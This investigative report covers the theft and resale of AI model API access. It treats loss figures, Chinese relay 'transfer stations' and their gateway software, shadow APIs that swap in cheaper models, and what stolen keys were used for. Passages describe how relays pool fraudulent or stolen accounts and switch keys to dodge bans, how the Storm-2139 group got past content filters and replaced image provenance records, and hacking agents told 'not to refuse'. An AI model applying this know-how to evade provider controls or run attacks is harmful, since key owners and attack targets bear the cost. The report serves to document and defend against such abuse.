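Three figures from Google's November report appear in most of the press coverage. In some incidents, charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day. Cumulative charges reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked access. One actor made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours.

Press reports of more than 500,000 calls and nearly $1 million in costs almost certainly describe one victim, so adding them up as separate incidents would count the same loss twice. Markovic attributes both to an actor who supplied stolen keys to Jet Night, a relay service, and says the calls left the victim with the costs. Duggan, who had read Google's report, also gives them as one case, as does the headline of Antipov (2026), *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* ("Half a million requests in 8 hours"). Sugue mentions a relay service that passed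 almost $1 million in costs to one company and, a paragraph later, "one case" with more than 500,000 calls, which reads like a different victim but is compatible with a single one.

The million may include charges from before or after the eight-hour burst. If it all built up in those eight hours, the charges ran at nearly $125,000 an hour, and each call cost just under $2. A program that sends a large amount of code to an expensive model with every request could cost that much. But Google's figure for a single day was "exceeding $100,000", which would be an odd way to describe a loss almost ten times larger.

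Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* reports a smaller burst in July 2024, when attackers sent 61,000 requests to Amazon's model service in three hours, out of more than 85,000 over several months. The trade news site MSSP Alert describes a July burst, also observed by Sysdig, of 80,000 calls in three hours that cost $24,000 to $30,000, or about 30 to 38 cents a call. These are probably the same event, though neither account explains the difference in the count. At $2 a call, the victim in Google's case would have paid at least five times as much per request. Models and typical requests changed a great deal between the two cases, so the comparison doesn't show how long the million took to build up.

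In the Google case, 500,000 calls in eight hours works out at about 17 a second. The July 2024 burst ran at six or seven a second, depending on which count is right. Both rates are too fast for anyone typing by hand, and Sysdig's researchers took the July burst as a sign that somebody had automated the requests and had shared or sold the access. According to MSSP Alert, a single user can make 500 to 1,000 calls a day or more. On that basis, Google's victim paid in eight hours for as many calls as 500 to 1,000 people would make in a day.

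### Other losses, and how firm the figures are

Okta's *signing in without actually signing in* lists three recent losses: a $25,000 bill for a software architect, $600,000 in credits at an AI testing organisation, and nearly $1 million at another organisation. Okta doesn't name the last organisation, whose loss could also be one of Unit 42's cases, the case in Google's report, or both.

The testing organisation is METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR (2026) reports that in March a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server that held an API key for METR's general account. The researcher had used AI to write the web application that controlled the agents, and a flaw in it silently switched off the login page, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. METR suspects that the attacker found the server by searching newly registered websites for words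 connected with AI agents. The attacker then asked one of the agents for its key.

The attacker used the key for three weeks and consumed credits worth about $600,000, or roughly $29,000 a day. The model developer had given METR the credits for free, so this figure is their commercial value, not METR's loss. The key gave access only to models that were already public. METR has stricter rules for keys to unreleased models and to models without the usual safeguards, and the researcher had no access to those keys. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried to phish its staff. METR had received a tip that they were after money and possibly frontier model access. It found no sign that they had obtained any non-public data.

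A team of three developers in Mexico reported a smaller loss, but one far larger relative to its usual bill. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes a Reddit post in which one of them said someone had used a stolen Google Cloud key to run up about $82,000 in Gemini charges in two days. The team normally paid $180 a month, so the charges equaled about 38 years of ordinary use.

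The table sets these amounts beside the evidence for them. They are charges before any refund.

| Case | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sysdig's first account, 2024 | $46,080 a day | Worst case, worked out from quotas and prices |
| July 2024 burst | $24,000 to $30,000 in three hours | Given as a range, so probably an estimate |
| Software architect | $25,000 | A bill that Okta mentions without details |
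| Three developers in Mexico | About $82,000 in two days | The victim's own post |
| METR, March 2026 | About $600,000 in three weeks | The victim's own report, valuing free credits |
| Google's cases, 2026 | Over $100,000 in a day; up to $1 million in total | Investigators' work for victims |
| Unit 42's cases | Nearly $1 million | Investigators' work for victims |

Most of these figures come from companies with defences to sell. Sysdig, Okta and Palo Alto Networks sell products meant to detect or prevent this kind of theft, and Google sells both cloud security and Mandiant's services. Their figures may still be accurate. Investigators working for a victim can normally see the actual charges, so their totals are better evidence than calculations from list prices. But the companies choose which cases to publish, and large losses make better publicity. As Duggan points out, Google gives no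 number of incidents or victims and no total loss, so nobody can work out an average from its report. The METR and Mexican cases are useful partly because the victims had nothing to sell. They confirm that losses of tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars do happen, though how often is still unknown.

### Waiting for the monthly bill

A company that checks its AI spending only when the monthly bill arrives would, on average, learn of an eight-hour burst like the one in Google's report about two weeks after it ended. If the thief kept going at $100,000 a day, the company would owe around $1.5 million by then. Like Sysdig's, this is a worst case, because a quota, a spending limit or the provider's own checks would often stop the traffic first.

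Even a daily summary could arrive after a burst had finished. At 17 calls a second, an alert that took an hour would still let about 60,000 calls through. For a small firm like the one in Mexico, almost any alert tied to its normal spending would have gone off early on the first day. Larger customers have a harder time spotting misuse, because their normal use is heavy and irregular. Business Standard (2026), reporting on a study by the security company CrowdStrike, lists warning signs such as a sudden rise in requests, or activity in an unfamiliar region or outside working hours.

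METR's staff missed the signs for three weeks. They often ran large tests and had got used to odd error messages about exceeding their limits, many of which meant nothing. The usage dashboard didn't show rejected requests to everyone. METR wasn't paying for the credits, so there was no growing bill to alert staff to the theft. At the time, METR also couldn't set a spending limit on that kind of key.

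All the victims above eventually noticed because the thief used so much. Resellers need volume to make money, so their thefts tend to run up bills that victims notice. A thief who wanted a frontier model for a particular purpose could use far less. At the prices in Sysdig's 2024 burst, a hundred requests a day would add $30 to $38 to the victim's daily costs, which a company with a large AI budget could easily overlook. Thefts of that size would be missing from nearly all the evidence in this section, since investigators mostly hear about a case after somebody has questioned a bill.

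## How stolen and fraudulent access is pooled and resold

Thieves can sell model calls they have no use for, usually through a relay service. Chinese developers call these services transfer stations, and Google calls the ones that run on unauthorised access "LLM Mixers". Besides stolen keys, relay operators use fraudulent accounts, promotional credit and shared subscriptions, and a buyer usually can't tell which kind of access was used for a given answer.

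### Suppliers, pools, storefronts and buyers

*An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) describes a Chinese forum where relay operators openly discuss their methods. Lenhard, a software engineer who had dealt with this kind of fraud while working on an AI gateway, divides the market into four layers.

At the top of the supply chain, card merchants sell virtual payment cards that pass American and European billing checks, and account merchants sell accounts they have registered in bulk. Pool operators combine dozens or hundreds of these accounts, manage their login tokens and rate limits, and switch to another account when a provider flags one. The relay sells access to the pool through a Chinese-language website, handles billing and runs customer support groups on WeChat. The buyers are mostly developers, startups and software companies looking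 for cheap access, plus some larger customers who want a model's answers for distillation. Many operators run both a pool and a relay.

Smaller trades serve these businesses. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentions platforms that supply phone numbers for sign-up checks, brokers who create false identities and dealers in unused quota. The GitHub page of sub2api, a popular relay program, lists 26 commercial sponsors. Markovic (2026) reports in *80,000 relay servers help users in China* that 15 of them sell model access through relays, two sell AI accounts and seven sell residential proxies, which send traffic through home internet connections so that it looks like an ordinary household's.

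Resellers make little effort to hide. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) describes sellers who advertise on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram and take payment in yuan. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites an occupant of a Beijing office building who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, reports in *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) on a survey of 100 relay services, 40% of which accepted cryptocurrency as well as ordinary money. It also found that payments from wallets with suspected links to China rose in the days after American developers launched new models, but it could not confirm the cause.

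Okta says people buy from this market because it is cheap, works in countries that the model developers do not serve and offers some anonymity. Buyers are hidden only from the model developer, because the relay operator can read every prompt. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports that China's Ministry of State Security warned developers in June 2026 about privacy breaches and illicit data trading at relays. besthub.dev's *What We Found in 428 AI Relay Services* summarises a study that found nine cases of tampered commands, 17 key leaks and one theft of cryptocurrency. A developer whose coding assistant sends a settings file through a dishonest relay could lose the keys in it, which may then be added to another pool.

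### What the gateway software does

Lenhard found that almost every relay ran on one of two open-source programs, one-api or new-api. An operator installs the program on a server and adds "channels", each pairing a provider with a pool of keys. The operator gives each buyer a new key that works only at the relay. The program accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's API, so the buyer only has to change the web address and key in their existing software.

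For each request, the gateway takes a provider's key from the pool, forwards the request, returns the answer and deducts the cost from the buyer's balance. The operator sets the price by applying a multiplier to the official price. At 0.1, for example, a $1 request would cost the buyer 10 cents. If a request fails, the gateway can retry it automatically. The provider sees the gateway's network address and the pooled account, but not the buyer.

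The newer program, new-api, started as a copy of one-api and adds self-service payment and support for image, video and audio models. Lenhard found one-api about four times as often as new-api.

None of this is unlawful in itself. Companies install the same software to put their own accounts behind one gateway, give each team a quota and track spending. Cimpanu (2026) notes in *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity* that companies also use gateways to store answers to repeated queries, so they pay for fewer tokens. The lawful resale market is also large. According to the blogger gogoduck912, annualised revenue at OpenRouter grew from $10 million in October 2025 to $50 million by the first quarter of 2026. Whether a resale operation is legitimate depends on whose keys the operator loads and whether the provider permits the resale.

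More recent scans found different programs. According to Markovic, the threat intelligence company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays over eight days, of which 9,456 ran sub2api and 1,353 ran its predecessor, Claude Relay Service. The total later passed 80,000. SOCRadar, a security company, describes sub2api as software that splits paid subscriptions among several users. Operators may have moved from one-api to sub2api over the summer, or Team Cymru and Lenhard may have looked in different places.

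The 80,000 figure is a count of servers, not businesses. One seller can run many servers, and some people may run a gateway only for themselves and their friends. But at least some of the servers were busy. Team Cymru saw more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connect to one group of 304 relays hosted in the United States and upload about 14 terabytes in eight days.

### Four sellers and their sources

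Jet Night has the clearest link to stolen keys. According to David (2026) in *LLMjacking: Why Cheap Unlimited AI Is a Red Flag*, it sells unlimited access for about $60 a month, and Google believes it runs on stolen keys. Google's evidence includes a theft that left one company with almost $1 million in costs. Jet Night would have needed more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to cover those charges. The case ties Jet Night to at least one theft, a link no one has published for most relays, but it doesn't show that all of Jet Night's keys were stolen.

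The AI security company Pillar Security linked another seller, silver.inc, to a campaign it named Operation Bizarre Bazaar. silver.inc offered models from more than 30 providers at 40–60% below the official price. Over 40 days in December 2025 and January 2026, Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions on a decoy that looked like exposed AI infrastructure. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes three connected actors who between them scanned the internet for exposed AI systems, tested what they found and sold the access.

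The 35,000 sessions often reported alongside silver.inc's name came from several attackers, some of whom were running a separate search for MCP servers. Techzine also gives an average of 972 attacks a day, which fits a 36-day period better than a 40-day one. Pillar Security's evidence suggests that silver.inc sold access without the owners' permission, but the larger uncertainty is how much of that access was to frontier models, which the evidence doesn't show. Some exposed AI systems run only downloadable models, while others are gateways that hold keys for OpenAI or Anthropic, like the ones Fishbein found.

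The reseller Poison Claude advertises that it pools accounts with free credit, such as the $100 that AWS gives new customers, and charges buyers 5–15% of the official price per token. It also sells monthly plans that limit the number of prompts but not their length. Okta found that buyers pay in cryptocurrency, receive a key and change a few settings so that Claude Code sends its requests to Poison Claude instead of Anthropic. Okta thinks the AWS accounts were probably registered fraudulently.

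A configuration mistake left the service's status page public, and it listed 881 users, 872 of them active. Since 99% of a service's customers are rarely busy at the same time, "active" may mean only that an account has not been suspended. Ecomagent, a similar service, made the same mistake and also had fewer than 1,000 users. It attributes its low prices to startup credit, which can be worth far more than a new customer's bonus. Google offers AI startups up to $350,000, and Anthropic offers between $25,000 and $100,000. Some of Ecomagent's documentation shows a response with an identifier from Google's cloud platform, which fits the claim. However, Okta's test returned no such identifier.

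The Chinese-language transfer stations form a market with many sellers. In passages quoted by the fraud news site Commsrisk, Qian's essay *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (ChinaTalk newsletter, May 2026) describes Chinese AI labs as a handful of customers in a much larger public market, where ordinary developers can use Anthropic's models for as little as 10% of the official price. The essay argues against treating the stations as a tool that a few of these labs built for distillation, which is how the White House and Anthropic had both described proxy networks earlier in the year. Anthropic had reported about 24,000 fraudulent accounts behind the labs' activity.

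Lenhard gives the most detailed account of how transfer stations get their supply. Operators create accounts in bulk to collect free credit. They dispute card payments after using the service, or pay with stolen cards from the start. They use prepaid cards with a small balance, so the provider can't collect more than the card holds. Some send their customers' requests through a company's support chatbot that doesn't strictly limit what it answers. Pools also hold accounts for Kiro and Antigravity, coding tools that include access to models. Lenhard doesn't list stolen API keys among these methods, but mentions elsewhere in the article that an operator may load stolen and leaked keys into a gateway.

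### How the prices are possible

| Seller | Price | Reported source of access |
|---|---|---|
| Jet Night | About $60 a month for unlimited use | Stolen keys, according to Google |
| silver.inc | 40–60% off | Exposed AI systems, according to Pillar Security |
| Poison Claude | 85–95% off per token | Promotional credit, according to its advertisements |
| Transfer stations in Qian's essay | Up to 90% off | Mixed |
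| Ten cheapest of 49 relays that Lenhard tracks | 94.1–97.8% off (each relay's median) | Mostly bulk accounts, free trials and unpaid bills |

One package on a price-comparison site offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan. Lenhard converts this to 13 cents of usage per dollar spent, but the correct reading is 0.13 yuan per dollar of usage. At about seven yuan to the dollar, the package cost roughly $60, or less than two cents per dollar of credit. The real saving may be smaller, because the operator sets the multiplier that determines how fast the credit runs out.

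A reseller that pays the official price can't offer discounts like these for long. At 90% off, model use with a list price of $100 brings in $10, which has to cover the accounts, servers, customer support and replacements for banned accounts. A very large customer might negotiate a lower price with a developer, but is unlikely to get it down to one-tenth of the list price. The reseller therefore needs access that somebody else has paid for, or that the provider gives away or sells cheaply for another purpose.

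Margins on resold promotional credit can be thin. Poison Claude earns between $5 and $15 when it sells the $100 credit from one AWS account at 5–15% of the official price. It profits only if opening or buying each account costs less than that, so it depends on registering accounts in bulk with little effort.

A monthly subscription has a fixed price and a usage allowance that the provider expects most subscribers not to exhaust. The full allowance may cost much more at API prices than the subscription does. Programs such as sub2api let several buyers share one subscription and use more of its allowance. The provider still receives the monthly fee but loses the light users whose unused allowance made that price possible.

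Stolen keys cost the reseller only what it pays the thief, if anything, but the supply is less stable because a victim who notices the bill will revoke the key. One seller told Okta that a newly "created" account was better than a hacked one for this reason. That seller had a history of cheating customers, so the remark was partly a sales pitch, but the reasoning is sound. A gateway reduces the problem by switching to another key when one fails.

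A relay can also earn money from its customers in ways they don't see. It can sell their prompts and the model's answers as training data, which Okta, citing ChinaTalk, describes as an important source of extra income. Or it can charge for an expensive model and supply a cheap one.

A low price is poor evidence of theft. silver.inc, which Pillar Security linked to break-ins, offered smaller discounts than Poison Claude, which says it uses free credit. A thief who pays nothing for access only has to undercut the official price by enough to attract buyers.

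### Whether buyers get the model they paid for

In *Real Money, Fake Models* (March 2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues audited what they call shadow APIs. These services sell indirect access to proprietary models in restricted regions, using their own credentials or credits, and do not disclose where the access comes from. The definition excludes OpenRouter, which discloses its routes, and gateways that people run with their own keys.

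To find the services, the researchers started with papers accepted at two 2024 conferences, ICLR and ACL, and identified 92 projects whose published code called a language model's API. The code in 21 of them pointed to at least one shadow API. They then searched GitHub for the same web addresses, found more projects and services, and repeated the search until nothing new appeared. They ended with 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China where some developers restrict access. The buyers in this sample were scientists, and the researchers don't treat buying from a relay as misconduct in itself.

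The operators of 15 of the 17 services gave no transparent information about their identity, and only one service had a valid company registration in China. Eleven services ran mainly on one-api or new-api. Four had closed by the time the paper was finished.

Zhang and colleagues then bought access from three of the more popular relay services and tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on each. They compared each relay's answers with answers from the developer's own API. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google and about 37% through the relays. Scores for harmful answers were sometimes higher through the relays and sometimes lower.

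The researchers used fingerprinting to look for substituted models. They sent carefully chosen questions to known models, recorded how each tended to reply, and compared those patterns with the relay's replies. Of the 24 combinations, 11 failed this test, and another three passed but differed substantially from the official model.

The 46% figure gives each of the 24 combinations equal weight, however many people bought it, so it is not the share of relay customers who receive a fake model. The researchers do not extend it to the other 14 services. Fingerprinting gives probabilities, and unreliable service can also change a model's answers. The researchers allege a deceptive claim only where the replies matched a specific different model. They did not test Claude, which Poison Claude and many transfer stations sell. An operator could also pass the test and switch models the next day.

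Even so, the audit is a reason to discount large estimates of how many people reach frontier models through relays. A customer who pays for a restricted model and receives a cheap one hasn't evaded the restriction. But someone who needs a frontier model for a difficult task is more likely to notice the substitution than someone who wants help with routine code, and can switch to another seller.

### Free access turned into an API

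Hou and colleagues' November 2026 study of 513 projects that repackage free access covers a different part of the supply. It excludes routes that rely only on paid subscriptions, developers' API keys or models on a user's own machine. It therefore doesn't cover stolen corporate API keys or most of what sub2api does.

On 83.2% of the 1,588 routes, the software imitates the product it takes access from by sending the same kind of network request as the official website or program. One project uses Freebuff, a coding tool. When a request arrives, it picks an account token, opens a free session, passes the request to Freebuff's server and returns the answer in a standard format. Another project, Chipotlai Max, turns the customer support chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle into a model for programming tools.

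Hou and colleagues examined 100 candidate projects by hand, kept 76, and used the features of those 76 to search GitHub for more. Just over half of the 513 projects in the final collection use the websites of DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen or ChatGPT. DeepSeek and Qwen are Chinese, so part of this activity is unrelated to evading American developers' restrictions. Only two of the initial 76 projects used Claude's website.

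Of the 62 services whose terms the researchers could read, 58 explicitly prohibited at least one thing the projects do, such as automated access, account sharing or redistribution. The study measures software rather than sales, so a project may serve thousands of paying strangers or only the person who installed it. On 298 routes, the software can import or save login credentials, which could include stolen session tokens.

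### How much of the access is stolen

No published source measures what share of resold access comes from theft, though press reports can give the impression that most of it does. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90 percent off*, which summarises Qian's essay, lists "stolen credentials" first among the things that keep prices low, followed by model substitution and the sale of users' prompts. Willison (2026), summarising Lenhard, lists free trials and unprotected chatbots first and says that resellers sometimes use stolen credit cards. Those cards pay for fraudulent accounts, so their use isn't evidence of credential theft.

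The more specific sources disagree less than the headlines do. Google ties Jet Night to stolen keys, while Okta ties Poison Claude and Ecomagent to promotional credit. Team Cymru says the sellers who supply accounts to relays exploit promotional offers and "possibly" steal credentials. Each firm sees the part of the market that its work exposes it to. Mandiant investigates break-ins, so it will mostly find relays that use stolen keys. Okta has more reason to look for fraudulent sign-ups because it sells protection against them.

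In an experiment summarised by besthub.dev, researchers set up their own relay and deliberately leaked its key on Chinese forums and in Telegram groups. Within days, at least seven other relays had added the key to their pools and were sending their customers' requests through it. Some operators, then, will use a key they find in public without knowing who owns it. However, the leaked key belonged to a relay, not to a customer of OpenAI or Anthropic, and operators may be more willing to take from each other. The result also does not show how many operators saw the key and left it alone.

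Providers are best placed to measure how much pooled access comes from each source. Team Cymru gave the affected companies the addresses of the relays it found, and each company can look up which of its accounts were used from those addresses. It could then separate accounts with false details, accounts whose subscribers had agreed to share them, and accounts of real customers who didn't recognise the traffic. None has published such a count.

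The answer would also depend on whether one counts accounts or tokens. A single corporate key that supplies $1 million of model use is worth as much to a relay as 10,000 new AWS accounts with $100 of credit each. Stolen credentials could be a tiny fraction of the accounts in the pools and still supply a large fraction of the tokens that relays sell.

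## What stolen access has been used for

A bill shows how much a thief used a model, but investigators have to read the prompts to learn what the thief used it for. They can do this if the victim had turned on full logging, if the provider kept copies, or if the thief unknowingly sent the prompts to a decoy. Few thefts leave such records, so the evidence on use is less complete than the evidence on cost. It is fairly good for sexual role-play and harmful images, and weaker for hacking. The best-known reports on distillation concern fraudulent accounts rather than stolen ones.

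### Role-play on other people's accounts

The largest published set of prompts comes from Sysdig, which began collecting prompts and answers in May 2024 from attacks on Amazon's model service in which the thieves had left logging on. About 95% of the prompts were role-play, in which the user talks to the model as if it were a character in a game. Most of these conversations were sexual. Many developers try to stop their models from producing adult content, so the users were often breaking the usage policy as well as using someone else's account.

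Many role-players use SillyTavern, a program that provides a chat window and characters but no model. Users have to connect it to a model and pay for every message, so long conversations get expensive. A market in cheap access developed around this hobby, and its sellers most often used a relay program called oai-reverse-proxy.

The 95% is a share of prompts, and Sysdig doesn't say how many people sent them. A role-player may send hundreds of messages in an evening, while somebody who wants help with one piece of malicious code may need only a few. The three-hour burst in July 2024 accounted for 72% of the requests Sysdig detected, so the customers of a single resale service may have had a large effect on the result.

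English made up 80% of the prompts and Korean 10%, and the rest were in Russian, Romanian, German, Spanish and Japanese. Sysdig filtered its data down to about 4,800 prompts, close to 5% of the 85,000 requests, so it may have removed the role-play before counting languages.

The sample also leaves out more careful thieves, who avoided accounts with logging on or, in some later attacks, turned logging off. Anyone planning a serious crime had more reason to take these precautions than someone chatting with a fictional character. Sysdig's captures are therefore strong evidence that role-play was common, but only weak evidence that worse uses were rare.

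They are also more than two years old. Claude 3 Opus was then among the most capable models, and people mostly used such models as chatbots. Models can now work alone for hours, so what thieves wanted in 2024 is a poor guide to what they want now.

### Getting around sanctions and bans

In the 2024 captures, Sysdig found a prompt from a person using stolen AWS credentials to get Claude's help with a university project, a chatbot that would let students look up their timetables and grades. Sysdig used names in the text to place the user at a Russian university. Amazon, Microsoft and other technology companies had restricted their services in Russia, for ordinary Russians as well as the government, after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Sysdig believes the user reached Claude through a bot hosted outside Russia, which passed on the prompts.

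The student broke Anthropic's rule on who could have access, but the project would not have broken its rules on content, so there was nothing for a request-level filter to block. Sysdig saw many other prompts in Russian but could confidently trace only this one to Russia. It also says that the buyers of stolen access include people banned by a model provider, but it gives no examples.

Other captured requests were similarly mundane. One user sent Claude a picture of a puzzle and asked for help getting a perfect score. Several asked the model to extract text from images, mostly of adult content.

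### Storm-2139

In late July 2024, Microsoft's AI incident team noticed that somebody was using a customer's API key to make sexual images of celebrities. The team revoked the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board. They belonged to customers of the Azure OpenAI Service, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL-E.

Microsoft sued the people it held responsible and named the group Storm-2139. In Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the company alleges that the group systematically stole keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft did not know how the group had obtained all of the keys. In May 2025, it said the customers had left the keys exposed on a public platform.

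#### A service for other people

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group into creators, providers and users. According to the complaint, the service depended on two programs. The first was de3u, a web application that let users request a picture by typing a description, without writing code or finding a stolen key. The second was a version of oai-reverse-proxy, which has the same name as the program that Sysdig found to be popular with role-players. This version passed each request to Azure, saved the finished image on a computer in Virginia and sent the result back to the user.

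The providers adapted these tools and supplied them to users, often with several levels of service and payment. Storm-2139 was in effect a relay service for people who wanted prohibited images, and it relied on more than Microsoft's services. Microsoft alleges that one defendant had a version of the proxy for Google's cloud platform, along with what appeared to be stolen Google keys, and that two others had versions that worked with several companies' models.

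According to the complaint, the stolen access was used to generate thousands of harmful images. They included intimate images of celebrities who had not consented, and other sexual and misogynistic material. Microsoft later added that some were violent or hateful. The company kept the images and the celebrities' names out of its court filings and told known victims about the case.

Azure attaches a record to each image it generates, identifying the image as AI-made. According to the complaint, the group's software could replace this record with its own. The records still helped investigators establish where many of the images came from.

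#### How many users

Microsoft has given different numbers of users. Its May 2025 article refers to ten people who used the tools to make images that broke its terms. In its complaint, Microsoft lists only seven users and accuses four of them of making harmful images. The other three, who appeared to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, allegedly accessed the service without permission but did not seem to have made anything that broke the terms. The complaint is probably more reliable because it describes each user separately.

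Both figures cover only people whom Microsoft singled out. An anonymous email to its lawyers described one proxy with more than 3,500 users. Microsoft published the email to show how members of the network had reacted to the lawsuit, but did not confirm the number. The sender was accusing rivals of theft and had a motive to exaggerate.

#### The legal claims

Microsoft filed the case in a Virginia federal court in December 2024, at first against ten unidentified people. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) lists it as a trademark case before Judge Michael Nachmanoff, though trademarks are a small part of it.

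The first claim in the complaint is under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Microsoft argues that Azure's computers are open only to customers who prove they have an account, and that using a stolen key is therefore unauthorised access. The company also had to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. It says its investigation cost far more than that, and that the value of the model use also exceeded the threshold.

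The second claim relies on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids getting around technical locks on copyrighted works. Here the copyrighted work is Azure's software and the lock is Microsoft's system of API keys. Microsoft also sued under federal trademark and racketeering laws, and under Virginia law for interfering with its property and its contracts.

The hacking claim depends on how the defendants got access, not on what they made, so Microsoft could bring it against the three users whose images apparently broke no rules. Similarly, a provider that sues over stolen access doesn't have to prove that the model's output was illegal.

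#### The seizure and the latest outcome

The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group relied on, and the filings became public on January 10, 2025. According to Microsoft, some members of the network then speculated about who the unnamed defendants were, posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, and emailed those lawyers to blame other members. The messages helped investigators identify people.

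On February 27, 2025, Microsoft named four defendants: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It had also identified one person in Illinois and one in Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. For a similar reason, it dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois, but kept the right to bring them again. It was preparing to refer members of the network to law enforcement in the United States and elsewhere.

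The latest outcome Microsoft reports is still the court-ordered seizure of the domains that the group used to sell access. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* lists the company's cases up to June 2026. The entry for this case mentions no judgment, arrest or sentence, though entries for other cases do, including prison sentences in Egypt and arrests in Nigeria over two phishing services. The people named in the lawsuit therefore remain accused, and Microsoft has reported no ruling against them.

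#### Why this case is the clearest

Storm-2139 is the clearest record of people using stolen keys to break a usage policy because Microsoft knew which customers owned the keys and, as the model's host, could examine the prompts and images. Sysdig could read prompts but usually didn't know who had sent them. The investigators behind the million-dollar cases published the charges but not what the buyers had asked the models for.

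Microsoft limited the Azure OpenAI Service to customers who met its criteria, and the stolen keys let the group in under those customers' names. The keys did not turn off the content filters, so users had to find other ways around them. Microsoft says it has since fixed the weaknesses they used. Because the group had many keys, users could go on experimenting even if Microsoft noticed the images and cut off one key.

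Microsoft isn't a neutral source. Its customers had left the keys exposed and its filters had let through thousands of images, so it had reason to portray the people responsible as sophisticated. But giving a false account of its own logs in a federal lawsuit would be a serious risk, and the central allegation, that people used stolen keys to make prohibited images, is hard to dismiss.

### Hacking on a stolen key

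A criminal who uses a frontier model for hacking risks losing the account and leaving a record under their own name. Using a stolen key removes both risks and the cost. In October 2026, the security company Bitsight reported that a seller on a restricted criminal forum was offering MONST3R-AI, a tool designed to run on stolen keys. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the buyer pastes in stolen keys for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, sets a budget and supplies a list of targets. An AI agent then searches the targets for weaknesses while the owners of the keys pay for the model.

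The seller doesn't host a model or, apparently, supply the keys. Buyers can replace a revoked key without the seller's help, so the seller loses little when a provider bans one account. The budget may be meant to keep a key from running out too soon. It could also keep the owner's bill small enough to go unnoticed, though Bitsight doesn't give that as the budget's purpose.

The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 scanned machines, but Bitsight could not verify this. A "finding" can be anything from a harmless setting to a flaw that lets an intruder take over the machine, so even an accurate total would mean little. Bitsight argues that the tool would be effective if even a small share of the findings were real, and it expects criminals to start selling stolen keys specifically for running scanners.

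According to Pogorelec, the arrangement bypasses the provider's safety training. This is doubtful if the claim refers to the stolen key, which bypasses only the account controls. The tool's instructions would still have to get the model to comply.

Bitsight's evidence is weaker than Microsoft's evidence on Storm-2139, because Bitsight found an advertisement, not a victim who had been billed for an attack run with their key. But the advertisement is unlikely to be pure invention, because others have caught hackers trying to run similar tools on models they had no right to use. For example, Amazon's decoys recorded agents searching for other people's API keys. The operators believed the agents were running on other people's model APIs.

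Zenity Labs, the research group of an AI agent security company, also used decoys to catch three more operators in the spring of 2026. The decoys imitated Ollama, which runs downloadable models on a user's own machine, and the gateway LiteLLM. Both programs are easy to leave open to the internet by mistake.

One operator sent a 140,000-character set of instructions for Strix, an AI agent that tests computer systems for weaknesses. They directed it at a well-known French auction site and repeatedly told it to try again when it failed. Zenity Labs blocked the attempt. Another operator connected HexStrike AI, which gives an agent about 150 hacking tools, but did not name a target. They first checked which models the decoy offered, so they may have been testing it for later use. The third used OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, with instructions to analyse how websites protect themselves and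 not to refuse. This person sent only test messages such as "hello" in 18 requests, and accidentally revealed the name of a GitHub account.

Nobody in these three cases stole a key. Ollama has no login by default, and the LiteLLM decoy accepted a placeholder key that its owners had deliberately set up. A real Ollama server would normally have provided only a downloadable model, though a real LiteLLM gateway might have forwarded the requests to a frontier model at its owner's expense.

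The decoys are better evidence of intent than an advertisement because Zenity Labs could read the operators' full instructions, which this kind of software sends to the model with every request. But someone who sets up a hacking tool on an open server isn't necessarily looking for a frontier model. They may want any model that is free and can't be traced to them.

Bitsight's study of 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026 suggests that many skilled hackers are moving away from the big providers altogether. Mentions of downloadable models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply. People can run these on rented machines, where no provider reads their requests or bans them, and some remove the model's safety training. Members of Chinese- and Russian-language forums rank models by how readily they comply. For these hackers, a stolen frontier key is worthwhile only if the model's greater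 capability outweighs its refusals and the risk of losing access. The seller of MONST3R-AI evidently expects some buyers to accept that trade-off.

### Distillation and the wider market

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but Anthropic and OpenAI object when competitors use it to copy theirs. Distilling Claude requires a very large number of its answers, and a company that Anthropic refuses to serve has to get them through somebody else's access or under a false name.

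In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with the model through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of nearly 700 per account. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* gives Anthropic's figures for each company.

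| Company | Exchanges | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning by agents, use of tools, and coding |
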